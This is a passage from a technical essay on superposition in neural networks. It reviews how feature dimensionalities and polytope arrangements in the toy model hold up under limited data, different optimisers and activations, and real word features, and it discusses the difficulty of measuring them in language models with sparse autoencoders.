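The toy model offers a way to tell them apart because its loss is the sum of each feature's error. One could train models of increasing size, with the same ratio of features to dimensions and a realistic range of densities, and record every feature's expected error and dimensionality at short intervals. If the suspicion is right, the individual error curves should consist mostly of plateaus and short drops, even when their sum is smooth. As the models grow, each drop should make up a smaller share of the total loss without taking up a larger share of the training time. If most features instead improve slowly throughout training, the idea would be wrong even for the toy model that inspired it.

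The test would have to follow individual features, because a large model has so many that some feature would be jumping at almost any moment. With hundreds of jumps in a run, any fall in the total loss would coincide with one by chance. A language model would be harder to test because nobody has a complete list of its features. Its loss can be split up by the word being predicted, and sudden drops for particular words would be suggestive, but they wouldn't show that features had moved from one geometric arrangement to another.

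## How far the pattern holds outside the original experiment

The networks in the 2022 experiment had unlimited data because a program generated new inputs throughout training. Their features were independent, and one matrix of weights both compressed and restored them. Real networks differ in all these respects. When researchers changed the conditions, digons still appeared in some cases, but the full set of fractions has appeared only in close copies of the original model.

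### Limited data

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same kind of model on a fixed set of T examples. The model had 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions. Sparsity was 0.999, so each example had ten active features on average. They scaled every example to length 1 and used the whole dataset at each training step.

With few examples, the columns of W formed an untidy scatter. The regular shape appeared only when Henighan and colleagues plotted the hidden vectors h_i = WX_i, where X_i is a training example. These vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. To measure this, they replaced features with examples in the formula for dimensionality:

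D(X_i) = ‖h_i‖² / Σⱼ (ĥ_i · hⱼ)²

Here ĥ_i is h_i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all T examples. A regular polygon is a tight frame, so the d/N rule predicts m/T, which is 0.4 for five examples and 0.2 for ten. The values in small datasets followed this prediction.

These polygons could have far more corners than a pentagon because examples are easier to store than features. Two random examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so most pairs are perpendicular, and the network never receives two examples at once. Each example also always has the same strength, so the negative bias and longer columns described earlier reconstruct examples exactly, although they distort weak features.

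It works for any number of corners if the hidden vectors are long enough. For 30 perpendicular examples, the squared length of each hidden vector would have to be about 46. Henighan and colleagues note that, with unlimited numerical precision, the model could memorise any number of perpendicular examples this way. In their trained models, the vectors were longest at about 30 examples.

With large datasets, the model stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995, but the five features had dimensionalities noticeably below 2/5. Henighan and colleagues think the ignored features caused this, since each adds a little to the denominator of D_i. If the 9,995 ignored columns had a length of only 0.01 and pointed in random directions, they would raise the denominator from 2.5 to 3 and lower D_i from 0.4 to 0.33. In the 30-dimensional model with 340 ignored features, columns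 of that length would add only about 0.001 to the denominator. A large number of nearly ignored features can therefore lower the dimensionalities in a cluster below the expected fraction even when its shape is intact.

Between these two regimes, neither the examples nor the features formed clean shapes, and the error on new data rose and then fell, a pattern called double descent.

Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn repeated the experiment and described their results in comments published with Henighan and colleagues' paper. Jermyn found the same three regimes but with different boundaries. His models began to store features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the regular arrangement of examples broke down at about 100 instead of 700. His test losses in the middle regime reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences.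 Hobbhahn used fewer features and less sparse data and found very similar arrangements.

Jermyn also tested what determines when models switch from memorising examples to learning features. Changing the weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights, did not change the dataset size required. When he varied the sparsity, the models learned features once each had appeared about ten times. At a density of 0.001, this takes about 10,000 examples, which lies between his threshold and the original one. The result was less clean with more hidden dimensions. In another test, one example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000, and the model stored it alongside four features, in place of the fifth, so a pentagon in the weights can include a memorised example.

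### Starting weights and optimisers

In the blog post *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, Shreyans Jain's models with six equal features formed pentagons or hexagons, depending on the seed and optimiser. This fits Elhage and colleagues' warning that two-dimensional models need several restarts.

Jain compared four optimisers. RMSProp, Adam and AdamW, which adapt the step size for each weight, all produced superposition. Plain stochastic gradient descent left features unlearned and did not produce superposition with any settings he tried. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F levelled off at about 2.5 when the features formed a pentagon and reached about 3 when they formed a hexagon. Chen and colleagues calculated the best column lengths for inputs with one active feature, which give norms of 2.6 and 3.2, so Jain's networks seem to have ended fairly close to the ideal version of each shape.

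This is a course project on a personal blog, and it does not report how often each shape appeared. It is reasonable evidence that training can stop at either shape, but not that one is more common than the other.

Dependence on the random seed may be less of a problem in larger models. Henighan and colleagues found that their results depended on it much less with more than three hidden dimensions. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing's replication of the 2022 experiment also produced similar plots of the jumps in D_i during training, so those jumps were not peculiar to one run. A more recent replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, reproduces the two-feature digon exactly and the large-scale pattern of superposition statistically, but does not attempt to reproduce the polytopes.

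### Other activation functions and architectures

The activation function affects both when superposition occurs and what shape it takes. In his replication, Kshitij Sachan found that the boundaries between ignoring a feature, superposing it and giving it a dedicated dimension looked quite different across activation functions. The network with squared hidden units, described earlier, formed one large block instead of small groups.

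Elhage and colleagues also tried adding a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

Rotating all the columns of W changes the function in this model, unlike in the original, so the individual neurons matter. Elhage and colleagues trained models with ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, running each setting 1,000 times and keeping the result with the lowest loss. With dense data, each neuron stored one feature. As the data became sparser, more neurons stored several. They describe these solutions by which neurons each feature uses, and they report no clusters of D_i. Hobbhahn replicated these experiments and got identical findings.

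The hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this model. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes the bias positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where the ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second model to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs the hidden ReLU. It had 100 features, 40 neurons and separate weights for input and output. The second model also used superposition when the features were sparse enough.

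Separate weights for storing and reading out features allow one feature to interfere with another more strongly than the reverse. This cannot happen in the original model, where W_i · W_j is the same in both directions. With separate weights, a neuron can store two features with weights of 2 and −1/2 and read them out with weights of 1/2 and 2. Each feature comes out at the right size, but the first produces a false signal of size 4 in the second, while the second produces one of size 1/4 in the first. Another neuron then suppresses the large false signal. A feature with separate weights also has no single column from which to calculate D_i.

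Changing only the loss can remove the small polygons. In the linear model from the first section whose loss counted just one target feature per input, 100 feature directions spread around a circle. If they were evenly spaced and equally long, each would have a dimensionality of 1/50.

### Features taken from real text

Prieto and colleagues kept the 2022 model but replaced its invented features with words. They used the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each feature is 1 if its word occurs in a passage and 0 otherwise. The features are known exactly, as in the original experiment, but they differ in frequency and many are correlated.

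The first test of correlation used 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, with neighbours more likely to occur together. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU model placed the features around a circle, as the linear model does. With six to ten dimensions, it formed digons. With 12, each feature had its own dimension. Digons can therefore form despite correlations, but only if the model has enough hidden dimensions. In two dimensions, 12 features evenly spaced around a circle each have a dimensionality of 1/6, which is not among the values in the 2022 plot.

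With real words, the arrangement depended on the size of the hidden layer. In a model with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but strengthened again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the months of the year formed a circle, and a linear decoder explained 98% of their variance.

The overlaps in these clusters help the model reconstruct words that occur together. When "Beatles" occurs in a passage, related words usually do too, and their positive interference strengthens the model's output for "Beatles". In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the model reconstructed the word better in context than alone. When the related words occur without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal.

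Weight decay favours a linear projection onto m dimensions because it requires a ‖W‖_F² of only m, while storing n features at full strength requires about n. With this projection, the average D* would be 1, as it is for the 2022 model on dense data.

Prieto and colleagues do not report D_i for the words, so their experiment does not rule out small orthogonal groups in parts of the model. The same model can also use several strategies. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words to the researchers' chosen standard, and another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder.

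### Overlaps between directions in language models

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to occur in real networks, but called the geometry results "much more uncertain". Nobody appears to have published a plot of D_i for the features of a trained language model, so it is unknown whether the values cluster or spread out. Ivanov and colleagues verified capacity saturation only in toy models, including in 3,200 training runs of their own, and acknowledge that nobody has directly measured spectral localization in real networks.

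The closest measurement comes from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), who treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They took each token's direction from the language model head, the matrix that converts the final hidden vector into a score for every token. They then scaled the directions to length 1 and averaged the squared inner products between different tokens. The average was roughly 1/m in four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

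Random directions have the same average, so the earlier estimate for random columns gives a rough value of D_i. For 50,000 tokens in 2,000 dimensions, the estimate is 0.038, about a tenth of the value for a square antiprism. The dimensionalities would add up to 96% of the available dimensions, but that total isn't evidence of an organised shape.

The average is also not enough to determine whether the directions form orthogonal groups. Suppose the 50,000 tokens formed 1,000 regular polygons in perpendicular planes, with 50 corners each. The average squared inner product would be 0.00048, almost the same as 1/2,000, but nearly every pair would be perpendicular. We would also need the spread of the inner products to distinguish this arrangement from a random one.

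Liu and colleagues examined how much the squared inner products between feature columns vary in toy models with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 hidden dimensions. Some features were more frequent than others, and inputs had one active feature on average. In the runs with strong superposition, an extra training term pulled every column towards length 1. Among columns longer than 1, the squared inner products varied less than they do between random vectors. When the features had similar frequencies, the variation was sometimes close to zero.

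Small orthogonal groups would produce the opposite result. In 30 dimensions, the squared inner products of 30 digons have about eight times the variance of those between random vectors, because a few are 1 and the rest are 0. The longer columns in Liu and colleagues' models instead resemble an equiangular tight frame. No two features in such a frame are perpendicular, so it forms a single block. Liu and colleagues count about m²/2 of these columns in m dimensions, or 450 in 30 dimensions. Each of them would have a dimensionality of about 1/15 if the other columns had no effect.

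The extra training term probably contributes to the difference from the 2022 result. It discourages the model from dropping features, so many more of them share the space. The data are also very sparse, which by Jermyn's argument favours large groups. The token measurements fit an even spread better than digons or pentagons, but only because the average D_i is so low. They do not show that language models contain equiangular tight frames.

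### Shapes found with sparse autoencoders

Language models may also use features other than tokens. Researchers look for these by training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Earlier studies described in *The Geometry of Concepts* found that the directions of related features cluster together, unlike the nearly perpendicular directions in the toy model. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this overlap between directions lets a model encode relationships and share information between features.

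*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) comes closest to a search for tegum factors. It groups dictionary directions from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by similarity to find subspaces that are nearly perpendicular to one another. It aims to find features that need more than one dimension, such as a circle for the days of the week. This kind of search could miss a digon, because the digon's two directions have a cosine of −1, and a method that links only directions with a high positive cosine would put them in different groups.

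Finding a regular polygon would not prove that a network uses superposition. Prieto and colleagues point out that networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, arrange the numbers in a circle even when the inputs are uncorrelated. These networks calculate with sines and cosines, and plotting those two values produces the circle. The network can store these two continuous quantities without superposition.

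### Obstacles to measuring D_i

Calculating D_i requires a complete list of features, which nobody has for a language model, and a mistake in the list changes the result. Each feature of a regular pentagon has a dimensionality of 0.4, but if one is missing from the list, the formula gives 0.42 for its two neighbours and 0.54 for the other two. If a sparse autoencoder lists one feature twice, with almost identical directions, each copy has a dimensionality of about 1/2 even if the real feature has a whole dimension to itself, so a cluster of these copies at 1/2 could be mistaken for digons.

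The length of a direction is also ambiguous. Doubling a feature's values and halving its column leaves the hidden vector unchanged but changes D_i. For example, halving one column of a digon changes the dimensionalities from 1/2 each to 0.8 and 0.2. In the toy model, the input fixes the scale. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher has to choose a scale, for example by setting every direction to length 1.

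Understanding a task well is not enough to know which features a network uses for it. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, which read a property from the activations with a linear formula, failed to recover whether each square was black or white. Neel Nanda later found that the model represents whether a square holds the current player's colour or the opponent's, and that linear probes can recover this. Anyone calculating D_i for "black" and "white" would have used the wrong features.

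Sparse autoencoders can run into the same problem in toy models. A commenter on the post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* considers two features that occur in combination and span a plane. The training activations don't show which two perpendicular directions the experimenters chose, so the autoencoder could learn any other perpendicular pair. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes another problem, in which the directions look geometrically plausible but do not match how the autoencoder's encoder behaves. This happens partly because the encoder passes only positive values, which works badly with digons.

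The method used to find features can also affect how many dimensions they seem to need. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies two versions of one method to layer 18 of the language model Qwen 3.5. Five dimensions capture most of the features from one version, but features from the other consistently need many more. Methods that assume one direction per feature discard this multidimensional structure.

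Other methods avoid some of these problems but measure something different. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* calculates the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's output to estimate the effective number of features a layer uses. This gives the overall amount of superposition, but two layers with the same amount could arrange their features completely differently.

One way forward is to test the methods where the true features are known. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge found that a sparse autoencoder recovered invented features almost exactly, but their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or needed more training. Recovering a feature's direction is not enough to calculate D_i, which also depends on the feature's length and on every other feature. Prieto and colleagues suggest using their word model as a benchmark,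 because it combines realistic correlations with feature directions that researchers can check.
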